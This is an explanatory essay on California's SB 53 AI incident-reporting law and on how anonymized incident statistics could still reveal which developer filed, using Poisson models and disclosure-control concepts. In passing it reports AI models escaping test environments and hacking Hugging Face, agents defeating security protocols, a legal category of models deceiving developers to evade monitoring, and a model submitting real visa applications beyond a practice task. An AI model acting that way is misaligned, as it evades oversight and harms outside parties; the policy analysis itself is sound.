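# Can anonymized statistics about AI safety incidents conceal which developer filed the report?

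## What must California report about AI safety incidents, and what must it withhold?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the companies that build the largest AI models to report certain serious safety incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers file their reports confidentially with the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES). OES must produce its own report every year, starting on January 1, 2027. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), describes that report's contents as "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents.

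Statistics hide individuals fairly easily when the numbers are large, as in a hospital table covering ten thousand patients. But SB 53 covers only a few companies, so a count of one or a narrow category may be enough for an informed reader to identify the company that sent in a report (the filer). How serious that is depends partly on what OES must hide, and the law is less clear about this than the word "anonymized" suggests.

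### Who reports, and what counts as an incident

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue face the civil penalty for failing to report, which is up to $1 million per violation.

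The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Weight theft or tampering: someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behavior), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. Catastrophic harm: a "catastrophic risk" materializes and does damage.
3. Loss of control: a developer loses control of a frontier model, and the model causes death or bodily injury.
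4. Deception: a frontier model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only outside tests designed to draw the behavior out, and only if the episode demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that, in a single incident, a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

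So deception, subject to two qualifications, is the only kind of incident a developer must report before anyone is harmed. The definition is so narrow that it did not cover the OpenAI break-in of 2026, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

### From discovery to review

Under Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to OES. The discovery may come well after the incident itself. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, which could be a police force rather than OES.

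The final text seems best read as requiring a second filing with OES after an urgent incident, though it leaves a little room for argument because the 15-day duty is "subject to" the 24-hour one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which introduced the urgent track, expected both reports. Its July 16 bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes a developer alerting law enforcement first and then still having 15 days to file with the state. Without the second filing, some of the gravest incidents could bypass OES, which writes the annual report.

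OES's reporting form must ask for at least four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of the model, meaning use inside the company

That list includes neither the company's name nor the model's. OES can ask for both, since the list is a minimum, and it would struggle to review a filing without them. But removing the company's name from a filing would leave every item the Legislature specified intact, including a date and a description that a reader could compare with the news.

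Members of the public can also report incidents, and the OES web page for the law, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, directs them to the same portal as developers. OES must review every incident report from a frontier developer and may review those from the public, but section 22757.13 sets no deadline for either kind of review. Developers can amend a report when they learn more, and they can voluntarily submit reports about models below the computing threshold.

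California's totals might also omit incidents that developers report only to the federal government. OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will comply with the federal rule instead, even if that rule doesn't require a report to California.

The public cannot see the filings, which are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the law that lets people request government documents. OES and the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after they "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity and national security. According to CalMatters (2025), even those copies may have redactions where companies claim trade secrets. The California constitution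 requires the Legislature to justify limiting public access in this way. The Legislature's reason was that the filings may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It did not mention embarrassment to the company, or that companies might report less if the public could identify them.

### What the annual report may contain

Subdivision (g) of section 22757.13 requires OES to produce an annual report, omit certain information from it, and send it to the Legislature and the Governor.

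SB 53 opens by defining twelve terms, but "anonymized" and "aggregated" are not among them. "Anonymized" could mean at least two things. On the weak reading, OES has to remove the names of companies and models. On the strong reading, OES has to make sure that a reader cannot work out who filed. The two readings have much the same effect in practice for a table about ten thousand people, but they quickly differ when there are only a few companies. Suppose OES wrote that one developer had reported a model evading its monitoring during internal use in March. That sentence satisfies the weak reading, but it fails the strong one if only one company had talked publicly about such an episode in March.

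OES must not include information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or that other laws prohibit it from disclosing. This list does not mention the developer's identity, though an exclusion might cover it in some cases. For example, naming a company whose model weights someone has just stolen might invite a second attempt, which is a cybersecurity problem. It seems harder to argue that the mere fact of having filed a report is a trade secret. In most cases, then, the filer's identity is protected only by the word "anonymized", which the law does not define.

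The omission looks more significant beside SB 53's protections for employees who report risks. A "covered employee", someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, may go to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law. From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual report on these disclosures. Like the OES report, it goes to the Legislature and the Governor and must contain "anonymized and aggregated information". Its list of things to leave out matches the OES list but adds the "confidentiality of a covered employee", so the drafters expressly protected the employee's identity but not the company's.

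That contrast supports the weak reading, but I don't think it is decisive. An "anonymized" OES report must also conceal someone's identity, and the developer is the most obvious candidate.

Under subdivision (g), each report covers the incidents OES has reviewed "since the preceding report", so an incident's year depends on when OES reviewed it, not when it happened or was filed. If a developer discovers an incident on December 10 and files on December 24, and OES finishes its review in late January, the incident belongs in the following year's report. The first report presumably covers everything since the law took effect. The delay between an incident and its review makes it slightly harder to match a yearly count to that year's news, but this protection disappears if OES prints the dates. Two filings about one event should count once, because OES reports on incidents rather than filings.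 A report from the public that OES chooses not to review should not count.

### Four terms for what a table can reveal

Statisticians who publish figures about businesses have terms for these problems, and four of them are enough to start with. The examples are invented.

A **cell** is one figure in a published table, such as "deception incidents reviewed in 2026: 3".

A **contributor** to a cell is a firm that filed at least one of the reports counted in it. If Firm A filed two of those three reports and Firm B filed one, the cell has three incidents but only two contributors.

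**Identity disclosure** happens when an observer works out which firm filed a report. If the statistics show one report of loss of control, and newspapers have covered only one injury from loss of control, at Firm A, readers will attribute the report to Firm A.

**Attribute disclosure** happens when an observer learns a fact about a known firm without singling out any report. For example, if the table's total is zero, every reader learns that OES reviewed no incidents from Firm A or any other developer.

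Removing names prevents neither identity disclosure nor attribute disclosure. The strong reading of "anonymized" would forbid identity disclosure. It probably would not forbid attribute disclosure, because the word usually concerns who is behind a record, and a total of zero summarizes no records.

### How the anonymity wording entered the bill

The version of SB 53 that reached the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025 had no annual incident report. Developers would have reported to the Attorney General, and the committee's staff objected that because nobody else would see the information, other decision-makers could overlook serious risks. The staff proposed amendments, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to them. The amendments added a public summary of incident and whistleblower reports, which the Attorney General would publish on the condition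 that it was anonymized and aggregated. They also allowed the Attorney General to share the reports themselves with other parts of government, and exempted the filings from the Public Records Act.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stated in its July analysis that the public summaries would not reveal trade secrets, the identities of reporters, or "which large developer the report concerns". This is the best evidence for the strong reading, that the summaries must conceal the developer. But the statement appears only in the staff's explanation. The amendment printed a few pages later contains the phrase "anonymized and aggregated information" and the list of protected matters, but no sentence about the developer's identity.

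The bill then changed considerably. A second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) of September 11, describes a version in which OES receives the incident reports and the Attorney General writes a separate report on employees. The enacted provision for that separate report expressly protects employees' confidentiality, which the July amendment did not. The September analysis repeats the words "anonymized and aggregated" but omits the July promise. The omission is weak evidence that the committee changed its mind, since the analysis summarizes the provision only briefly and the bill kept the phrase. The committee probably did intend that readers should not learn which developer had filed, but neither it nor the Legislature set a standard for how difficult it must be to infer the developer's identity.

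The September version also required reports of fewer kinds of incident than the July version. It dropped weight theft that hurt no one, loss of control that only damaged property, deception with no showing of increased catastrophic risk, and the first time a model crossed one of its developer's own danger thresholds, which could have been fairly routine. The enacted reporting duty is broader in one respect, since it has no revenue limit, while the July amendments would have applied it only to developers with more than $100 million in revenue. Still, the Legislature kept the anonymity wording while removing many of the events that might have helped a single report go unnoticed.

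### Whether the public will see the report

Subdivision (g) requires OES to send the report to the Governor, and to the Legislature under section 9795 of the Government Code, which governs agency reports in general. It does not require OES to publish the report. Under the current version of section 9795, in Public.Law's *Government Code section 9795*, agencies send electronic copies to the chief administrative officer of each house and to the Legislative Counsel, the Legislature's lawyer. A summary of no more than one page goes to every member of the house or houses concerned.

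A later part of the same section, as the California Legislature (2010) enacted it, also requires a state agency to post such a report on its own website. Public.Law's *CA Gov't Code Section 9795* has the same sentence as of January 2025. The Legislature amended the section in June 2025, but it is unlikely to have dropped web posting from a section that now relies on electronic copies, so it is safest to assume that the OES report will go online. The Public Records Act exemption also supports this assumption, because it covers the filings and the employee reports but not the annual report that OES compiles from them.

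OES cannot use the annual report to give legislators more detail than the public, because both get the same document. If legislators need the particulars, OES has to send them the filings separately.

### What OES has published so far

By early December 2026, little guidance was available on how OES will anonymize its figures. As of August 21, the OES page had the portal and some background on the law, but no disclosure rules and no early report. The state's public register of required reports (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*) listed a due date of January 1, 2027, and showed no filing as of August 7.

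The evidence from the autumn is indirect. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report of November 10 with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats the handling of incident information as one of the design choices California still has to make. Eight days later, the Governor's office announced recommendations, prepared in consultation with OES, that would expand incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals and do not change what OES owes in January. No OES rule on anonymization has surfaced since, and section 22757.13 does not require one. It mentions regulations only for designating federal reporting rules.

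## How many developers can file, and how many incidents will be counted?

How easily a reader can identify a filer depends largely on two numbers: how many companies could have filed and how many incidents OES counts. A report's **candidate set** is the group of companies that, as far as an observer knows, could have filed it. OES has published neither number, but the law and the events of 2026 suggest that both are small.

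### Which companies SB 53 covers

The law's two thresholds are 10^26 training operations for a frontier developer and $500 million in annual revenue for a large frontier developer. The revenue is for the previous calendar year and includes that of the company's affiliates.

Few companies can afford to cross the first threshold. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and training runs might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Newer chips are cheaper per operation, so the cost is falling.

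SB 53 does not require the state to publish a list of covered companies, and there does not seem to be a complete public list of the frameworks companies have published under it. The nearest thing is *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, "and others", as developers subject to Californian and EU rules. Meta is an obvious fifth candidate. The guide mentions it as a frontier company that declined to sign the EU's code of practice, but doesn't specify whether California's law covers it.

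An observer could compile a fuller list of possible filers from public information, because SB 53 makes most covered companies identify themselves. Every large frontier developer must publish its safety framework conspicuously on its website. Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. That report must include the model's release date and intended uses, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

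The observer's list would still contain some errors. It could include companies that SB 53 does not cover, because companies can publish frameworks voluntarily, as the major developers did before the law existed. It could also miss a company, such as a well-funded start-up, that has less than $500 million in revenue and has begun a large training run but released nothing. Such a company must report incidents but does not have to publish either document. It would also have less incentive to file than the larger developers, because it would face no civil penalty for failing to report. Five to ten companies seems a reasonable guess for the whole candidate set.

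The set of covered developers could also change, since California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It has to consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* lists which companies to cover among the design decisions California faces.

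### What Anthropic's training figures imply

In December 2026, Anthropic published figures that might seem to cast doubt on whether the law covers the company. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents data on how its models have improved since 2023. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That count includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run, according to a later clarification on Twitter described in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

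Anthropic may not be exempt. A company's status depends on its largest training run, so one model above 10^26 is enough, even if the company never releases it. A run that has only started also counts if the company intends it to pass the threshold. Kaplan's statement covered only "most" of Anthropic's released models, so it doesn't rule out a model above the threshold. One commenter under backslashN's post pointed out that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may have exceeded it. Anthropic's charts also include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

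Another Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also said a lower threshold could bring more Claude models under regulation. "More" suggests that the law already covers some. Anthropic is very probably a frontier developer, although none of this proves that a Claude model has exceeded 10^26 operations.

The disclosure matters more for which incidents Anthropic must report. The duty covers only critical safety incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". If a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations deceived Anthropic to escape monitoring, Anthropic could report the incident voluntarily but would not have to. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its peers do. If so, a larger share of its incidents may fall outside the law, and an informed reader might consider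 Anthropic a less likely source of any given report.

It can be hard to tell whether a model counts even when the computing figures are known. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total of 9 × 10^25 is below the threshold. If the company then trains the same model with another 2 × 10^25 operations and sells it under a new version number, the new version is a frontier model, at 1.1 × 10^26. The definition does not mention computing used for a larger model whose outputs the developer used as training data, so a company could argue that this computing doesn't count.

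It is unclear whether Anthropic added up its figures the way the law requires. AI companies usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders can list the covered companies much more confidently than the covered models.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. Pho reported that California nevertheless said the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

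The most likely reason is the narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which requires actual harm in every case except deception. The hack caused no reported injuries and no reported losses on the scale of a catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category might have fit the episode. In September, Governor Newsom described AI agents that had worked to defeat AI companies' security protocols, which sounds like subverting a developer's controls. The exemption for tests might not have helped OpenAI much, because it applies only if the test was designed to draw out that behavior. But a model can break out of a test environment without deceiving anyone. The episode must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and a company could argue that a hack of one platform does not.

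According to IT之家, McCandlish gave a different explanation, which was that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Models below that threshold would be excluded no matter how much harm they did. This is weak evidence about OpenAI's models, since McCandlish works for a competitor and acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data. But which explanation is right matters for reform, because including the hack would have required a change to the computing threshold if that excluded it, or a broader definition of an incident if the definition did.

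### How many incidents the first report might count

No count of the incident reports Cal OES has received had appeared by early December 2026. The Cal OES page for the law gives none, and in August the agency's list of *Reports to the Legislature* included no report on AI incidents.

Even a figure for submissions to the portal could overstate the number of incidents, because large developers also use the portal to send OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Five large developers on that schedule would send 20 summaries a year even if no incidents occurred, and none of those summaries would belong in the annual count.

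The first count will probably be very low, quite possibly zero. In November the Governor of California referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. If the state treats the others as it treated the Hugging Face hack, almost none will appear in the OES total. Reports from the public could raise the total a little if OES chooses to review them.

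The total also depends on what OES treats as a single incident, which SB 53 does not define. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. It found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. This probably wasn't a critical safety incident, but if a similar episode were, OES could reasonably count it as one incident, two or 20. In such a small table, that choice could affect the total more than any real change in safety.

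Federal reporting could reduce California's count further. According to Hoefer, the White House's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and in October it put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a federal reporting process. If OES accepted the resulting rules as equivalent to California's, some incidents might be missing from its count.

### How proposals to widen reporting would change the count

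In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connected the request to the Hugging Face hack. According to Constantin, OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. This would at least remove an ambiguity. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model partway through its first training run may not be one yet, even though its developer is already covered.

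OpenAI's fairly narrow definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face hack would probably have qualified, and the word "could" might extend the definition to some failed attempts. A model that deceived only its own developer would not meet the definition. Judging by the summer's disclosures, this change might add a few incidents a year, from at least three companies.

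Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), issued on September 18, directed the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to state AI law by November 16, including a broader definition of critical safety incidents. The definition was to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reported that the recommendations could form the basis of a special legislative session. If the Governor's figure of "dozens" of incidents is indicative, the annual count could rise to dozens too. But companies had already disclosed many of those incidents under their own names, so the larger total would hide filers less well than it might appear to.

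The Government Operations Agency's report came out on November 18. The summary from the Governor of California recommends expanding incident reporting and setting baseline safety standards for all AI companies, but it does not define the new incidents or specify whether every company would have to report them. If every company did report them, the number of possible filers would grow along with the number of incidents, which would protect anonymity more than extra incidents from the same few companies.

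Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers' models, according to IT之家. This would cover more Claude models, and perhaps some large companies that have never trained a model above 10^26 operations, but it would not add any new kind of incident. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. That might raise the count the most, since an incident can be a near miss even if no one was harmed.

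None of these proposals will affect the report due in January 2027. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office that month, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But unless legislators use a faster procedure, a California bill passed in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028, and the first report to cover a full year under a wider definition would be due in January 2029.

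## How can a count reveal which firm filed?

A total can point to a firm even without names, dates or details, because readers have some idea which firms are more likely to file.

### Six firms and one incident

Suppose SB 53 covers exactly six firms, A to F, and an observer knows this. On average, A files three reports a year, B two, C one, D 0.5, E 0.3 and F 0.2, for a total of seven. For simplicity, assume that every report describes a separate incident and that OES reviews each report in the year it arrives.

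Suppose also that the firms file independently, and that the number of reports each firm files in a year follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that happen at random at a steady average rate. A firm that averages λ reports a year has probability e^-λ of filing none in a given year and λe^-λ of filing exactly one, where e is about 2.718.

Now OES publishes a total of one. If A was the filer, A filed once and the other five firms filed nothing. The probability of that combination is:

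3e^-3 × e^-2 × e^-1 × e^-0.5 × e^-0.3 × e^-0.2 = 3e^-7

The same calculation gives 2e^-7 for B, e^-7 for C, and so on. The six results add to 7e^-7, which is the probability that the total is one. So once the observer sees a total of one, the probability that A filed is 3e^-7 divided by 7e^-7, or 3/7, about 43%. The exponential terms cancel, leaving A's share of the summed rates.

Larger totals work in much the same way. Geyer (2023), in *Stat 5421 Notes*, proves that independent Poisson counts have a multinomial distribution given their total. It is as if each incident were assigned to a firm by rolling a weighted die that lands on firm A 3/7 of the time. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that what happens in one short interval of a Poisson process is independent of what happens in any other, so knowing the source of one incident doesn't help predict the source of the next.

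If the total is three, the probability that A filed none of the incidents is (4/7)^3, or 19%, so the probability that it filed at least one is 81%. The probability that A filed any particular incident is still 43%. A larger total makes the observer surer that A filed something (attribute disclosure), but doesn't help the observer match an incident to a firm (identity disclosure).

### When the assumed rates are wrong

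Seven incidents a year is probably far more than OES will count under the current law, but only the ratios between the firms' rates affect the result. If every rate were 70 times lower, the firms would together file one report every ten years, and there would still be a 43% probability that A filed the report of a lone incident. For the same reason, an observer can ignore a general rise in incidents, which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect as AI improves, if every firm's rate rises by the same proportion.

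Mistakes about one firm's rate relative to the others matter much more. If A's true rate is one report a year and not three, the correct probabilities are 20% for a single incident and 49% for three. An observer who relied on the original rates would get 43% and 81%, which is badly overconfident. An observer who knew nothing about the rates and treated all six firms alike would get 17% and 42%.

An observer who is unsure about the rates can learn about them from the total. Suppose the observer thinks A's rate is equally likely to be three or one, and is sure of the others. A total of one is about five times as likely if A's rate is one, so seeing that total makes the lower rate more probable. The probability that A filed is then 24%, lower than the 31% from averaging 43% (if A's rate is three) and 20% (if it is one).

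Real observers will have to guess how often each company files, since OES has not yet published a report from which they could estimate it. Counting a company's publicized failures could mislead them, because its filing rate depends on how often its models cause serious incidents, whether those models are above the computing threshold, and whether the company notices and reports the incidents. A firm that monitors its models closely could have both the highest filing rate and the best safety record.

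The assumption of independence could also fail, because one flaw in a model might cause several incidents in quick succession. In the extreme case, if incidents always came in threes from a single firm, a total of three would be no more informative than a total of one is under independence, and the probability that A filed would fall from 81% back to 43%.

None of this protects A very well. Even when the probability that A filed is only 43%, A is the obvious suspect, and people will suspect it in the 57% of cases where another firm filed.

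### What a rival firm can infer

Other developers know more than the public because each knows what it filed. If Firm B filed nothing, it can remove its own rate from the calculation. That leaves a sum of five, so A's share rises from 3/7 to 3/5. The table compares what B can infer with what an outsider can.

| Firm | Reports a year | Outsider: filed the only incident | Outsider: filed at least one of three | Firm B: filed the only incident | Firm B: filed at least one of three |
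|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 43% | 81% | 60% | 94% |
| B | 2 | 29% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 1 | 14% | 37% | 20% | 49% |
| D | 0.5 | 7% | 20% | 10% | 27% |
| E | 0.3 | 4% | 12% | 6% | 17% |
| F | 0.2 | 3% | 8% | 4% | 12% |

B also has an advantage if it filed one of the three incidents itself, because it can subtract that one and consider only who filed the other two. The probability that A filed at least one of those two is 84%.

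*Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of a European handbook on statistical disclosure control, treats competitors and other well-informed parties as the typical "intruders" in business statistics, meaning people who try to uncover confidential figures. In one of its examples, an agency publishes the combined turnover of a region's only two mining companies. Each company can subtract its own turnover to find the other's exactly. If the region has four, three could pool their figures to work out the fourth's, although it is more likely, according to the handbook, that someone such as a financial adviser would already know all three.

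AI developers share advisers too. Suppose a law firm or a safety evaluator works for B, C and D and knows that none of them filed. That leaves A, E and F. If the count is one incident, the probability that A filed it is 86%, and if the count is three, the probability that A filed at least one is 99.7%.

The filer can also learn about its rivals. If the total is one and A filed it, A knows that the other five filed nothing. *Frequency tables*, another chapter of the handbook, calls this within-group disclosure. Its example is a table of six divorced people, five working full time and one part time, from which the part-time worker can tell that all the others work full time.

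A published report reaches competitors and advisers as well as ordinary readers, so OES can't judge its safety by what an ordinary reader could infer. On the strong reading of "anonymized", the 60% and 94% in the table are more relevant than the 43% and 81%.

### How much cover public reports provide

OES may also count incidents that the public reports, in which case the filer might not be a developer. Suppose OES counts one such incident a year on average. The summed rates rise from seven to eight, and the outsider's probabilities for A fall from 43% to 38% when the count is one and from 81% to 76% when it is three. The outsider would struggle to subtract the public's reports, because Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page lets the public submit them confidentially, as developers do. But if OES published separate totals for developers and the public, the public's reports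 would no longer help conceal which developer filed.

Reports from the public also provide rather superficial cover, because each one still concerns some company's model and does nothing to hide which company that is. Readers probably care more about which company had the incident than about who told the state. The Assembly committee's staff had the same priority in July 2025, when they wrote that the summaries would not reveal which large developer a report concerned.

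### Why ten incidents may be no safer than one

A count of ten incident reports isn't necessarily safe to publish, because one developer may have filed all ten. In an ordinary table of people, it is a reasonable rule of thumb that a count of ten is safe and a count of one is not, because each person counts once and a cell of ten has ten contributors. A table of incidents is more like a table of sales, in which each firm contributes a different amount and the total doesn't show how many firms are behind it. The handbook's chapter on such tables gives the example of a cell with a turnover of 48, followed in brackets by the number of firms that produced it, two.

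In the six-firm example, all ten incidents would come from one firm only about once in 4,700 cases. That figure assumes that incidents are independent, but real incidents can cluster. If the Anthropic model's 20 visa applications had qualified as incidents and OES had counted each one separately, the public would have seen a count of 20 that came from a single firm.

A higher incident count doesn't hide A's involvement, even if several firms contribute. If filings are independent, the probability that A filed at least one of ten reports is 99.6%. If A files nearly all the reports every year, the published total is a close estimate of A's own total. The handbook gives a similar example, in which one company accounts for 99% of a region's mining turnover.

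OES therefore has to decide whether it is protecting incidents or firms. Computer scientists make a similar distinction. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes *event-level privacy* as protection based on comparing databases that differ in one event, such as a single transaction. Applied to OES, it would limit what readers could learn about any one incident. But if A had filed eight of the ten, readers might still detect a pattern in those eight together. Protecting A would require comparing the database with one that lacked all eight, so the number of contributors is a better starting point for numerical safety tests than the number of incidents.

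### What a zero reveals

If the total is zero, readers can tell that no firm filed, even if they don't know the filing rates or have a complete list of covered developers. The glossary *Statistical Disclosure Control*, on the Dutch statistics agency's website, defines attribution to include ruling out an attribute for someone as well as linking one to them.

A zero is more informative in compulsory data than in a survey, because a survey that finds nobody with a rare condition may have missed the people who have it. According to *Frequency tables*, sources with full coverage, such as a census, are a particular concern because readers expect to find everyone in them. Reporting under SB 53 is also compulsory, so sampling error can't explain a zero.

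But incidents may have occurred even when the count is zero. In the six-firm example, a year without any filings would occur about once in 1,100 years, so an observer who saw one should suspect that the assumed rates were wrong or that someone had failed to report. A failure to report is plausible in California. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", as Pho reported in Mission Local.

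An employee who knew of a reportable incident at Firm A would learn from a count of zero that A had not filed, unless OES was still reviewing the report or A had used a federal reporting route. This would be useful to a potential whistleblower, and most people would probably be glad that the statistics revealed it.

A zero in January would also show that OES had counted none of the publicized incidents it had finished reviewing. OES has already ruled out the OpenAI hack.

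*Frequency tables* recommends making zeros ambiguous to prevent this sort of disclosure about a whole group. That makes sense for a health or income table but seems harder to justify here, since having filed nothing rarely embarrasses a company. The main argument for ambiguous zeros is that they protect companies that file in later years. If OES published a plain zero in years with no reports and something vaguer in others, the vaguer entry would show that somebody had filed.

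### How detail shrinks the candidate set

So far the observer has had only a total. If OES also breaks the incidents down by kind, date or setting, the observer can rule firms out.

Three yes-or-no attributes can divide the candidates into eight groups, which is enough in principle to tell up to eight firms apart. OES will have that much information about every incident from its reporting form. The form covers the date, internal use and the reasons the incident qualifies, which should indicate its kind. Sorting incidents by the four kinds, internal use and half-year produces 16 cells, and with only a few incidents, most cells will contain zero or one.

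Suppose the six firms' total is one, and OES describes the incident as deception during internal use in the second half of the year. The observer starts with a 7% probability that Firm D filed, and has formed some beliefs about the industry from news and company statements:

- **Deception.** B and E don't monitor their models closely enough to catch one deceiving them. That leaves A, C, D and F, whose rates add up to 4.7, so D's probability rises to 11%.
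- **Internal use.** Staff at A and F use only older models that are too small for the law to cover. That leaves C and D, and D's probability rises to 33%.
- **Second half of the year.** C shut down its only covered model in June, so the filer must be D.

D was an unlikely candidate at the start, and the total alone protected it fairly well. Three ordinary details removed that protection completely.

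Real evidence often shifts the probabilities without ruling out any firm. The observer can account for this by multiplying each firm's rate by the fraction of its incidents that would fit the description. A files six times as often as D, but if 20% of A's incidents and 80% of D's involve internal use, A is only 1.5 times as likely as D to have filed a report about internal use. The details also have to distinguish between the firms. If all six use their models in the same way, learning that an incident involved internal use doesn't change the probabilities.

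Once the observer has identified a filer, each additional table can reveal something new about it. *Frequency tables* gives an example from the 2001 UK census, in an area of 184 people. One table showed that only one man there was aged 85 or over. A second table, which broke the same people down by health, showed that he had poor health and a limiting long-term illness. Similarly, if the observer has worked out that the only deception incident was D's, a separate table of reporting times by incident type would reveal how long D took to report it.

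### Why k-anonymity is not enough

One common response to this problem is k-anonymity. *A-COMPASS* (2026) gives the standard definition, which requires every combination of identifying attributes in a table to be shared by at least k records. These attributes, called quasi-identifiers, don't name anyone but can single someone out when combined. For OES, they would be the kind of incident, whether it happened during internal use, and the date. If k were three, OES could not describe a deception incident during internal use in the second half of the year unless at least two other incidents fitted the same description.

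If the records are incidents, all three could belong to D, so OES would have to require records from three different firms. That requirement can still fail to hide who filed. Suppose OES reports that four different developers each filed a deception incident, and the observer still believes that only A, C, D and F could have detected one. The observer can then infer that all four filed, even without knowing which incident belongs to which firm.

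Privacy researchers call this a homogeneity attack. *Disclosure Risk from Homogeneity Attack in Differentially Private Frequency Distribution* (2021) illustrates it with 12 patient records in three groups of four. The patients in each group have the same coarsened age and zip code, so the data is 4-anonymous. But everyone in the last group has the same medical condition, so anyone who can place a patient in that group learns the diagnosis. *The Hardness and Approximation Algorithms for L-Diversity* (2009) explains that a larger k would not solve the problem, because k-anonymity does not limit how many members of a group share the sensitive fact. *Producing Safe Tables*, a manual for disclosure-control software, describes the same risk in tables of counts and warns that a minimum cell size is not always adequate protection.

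A published count of zero is the extreme case. Readers know that none of the six firms filed, even though all six are in one group, the largest possible.

Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed a stricter rule called l-diversity. In one version, no more than 1/l of the records in a group may have the same sensitive value. With l set to two, someone who knows only which group a patient belongs to can be at most 50% sure of the diagnosis. The rule works poorly when the sensitive fact is whether a firm filed, because that fact has only two possible values. To hide both filing and not filing, OES would need exactly half of the firms in each group to have filed, which it can't arrange.

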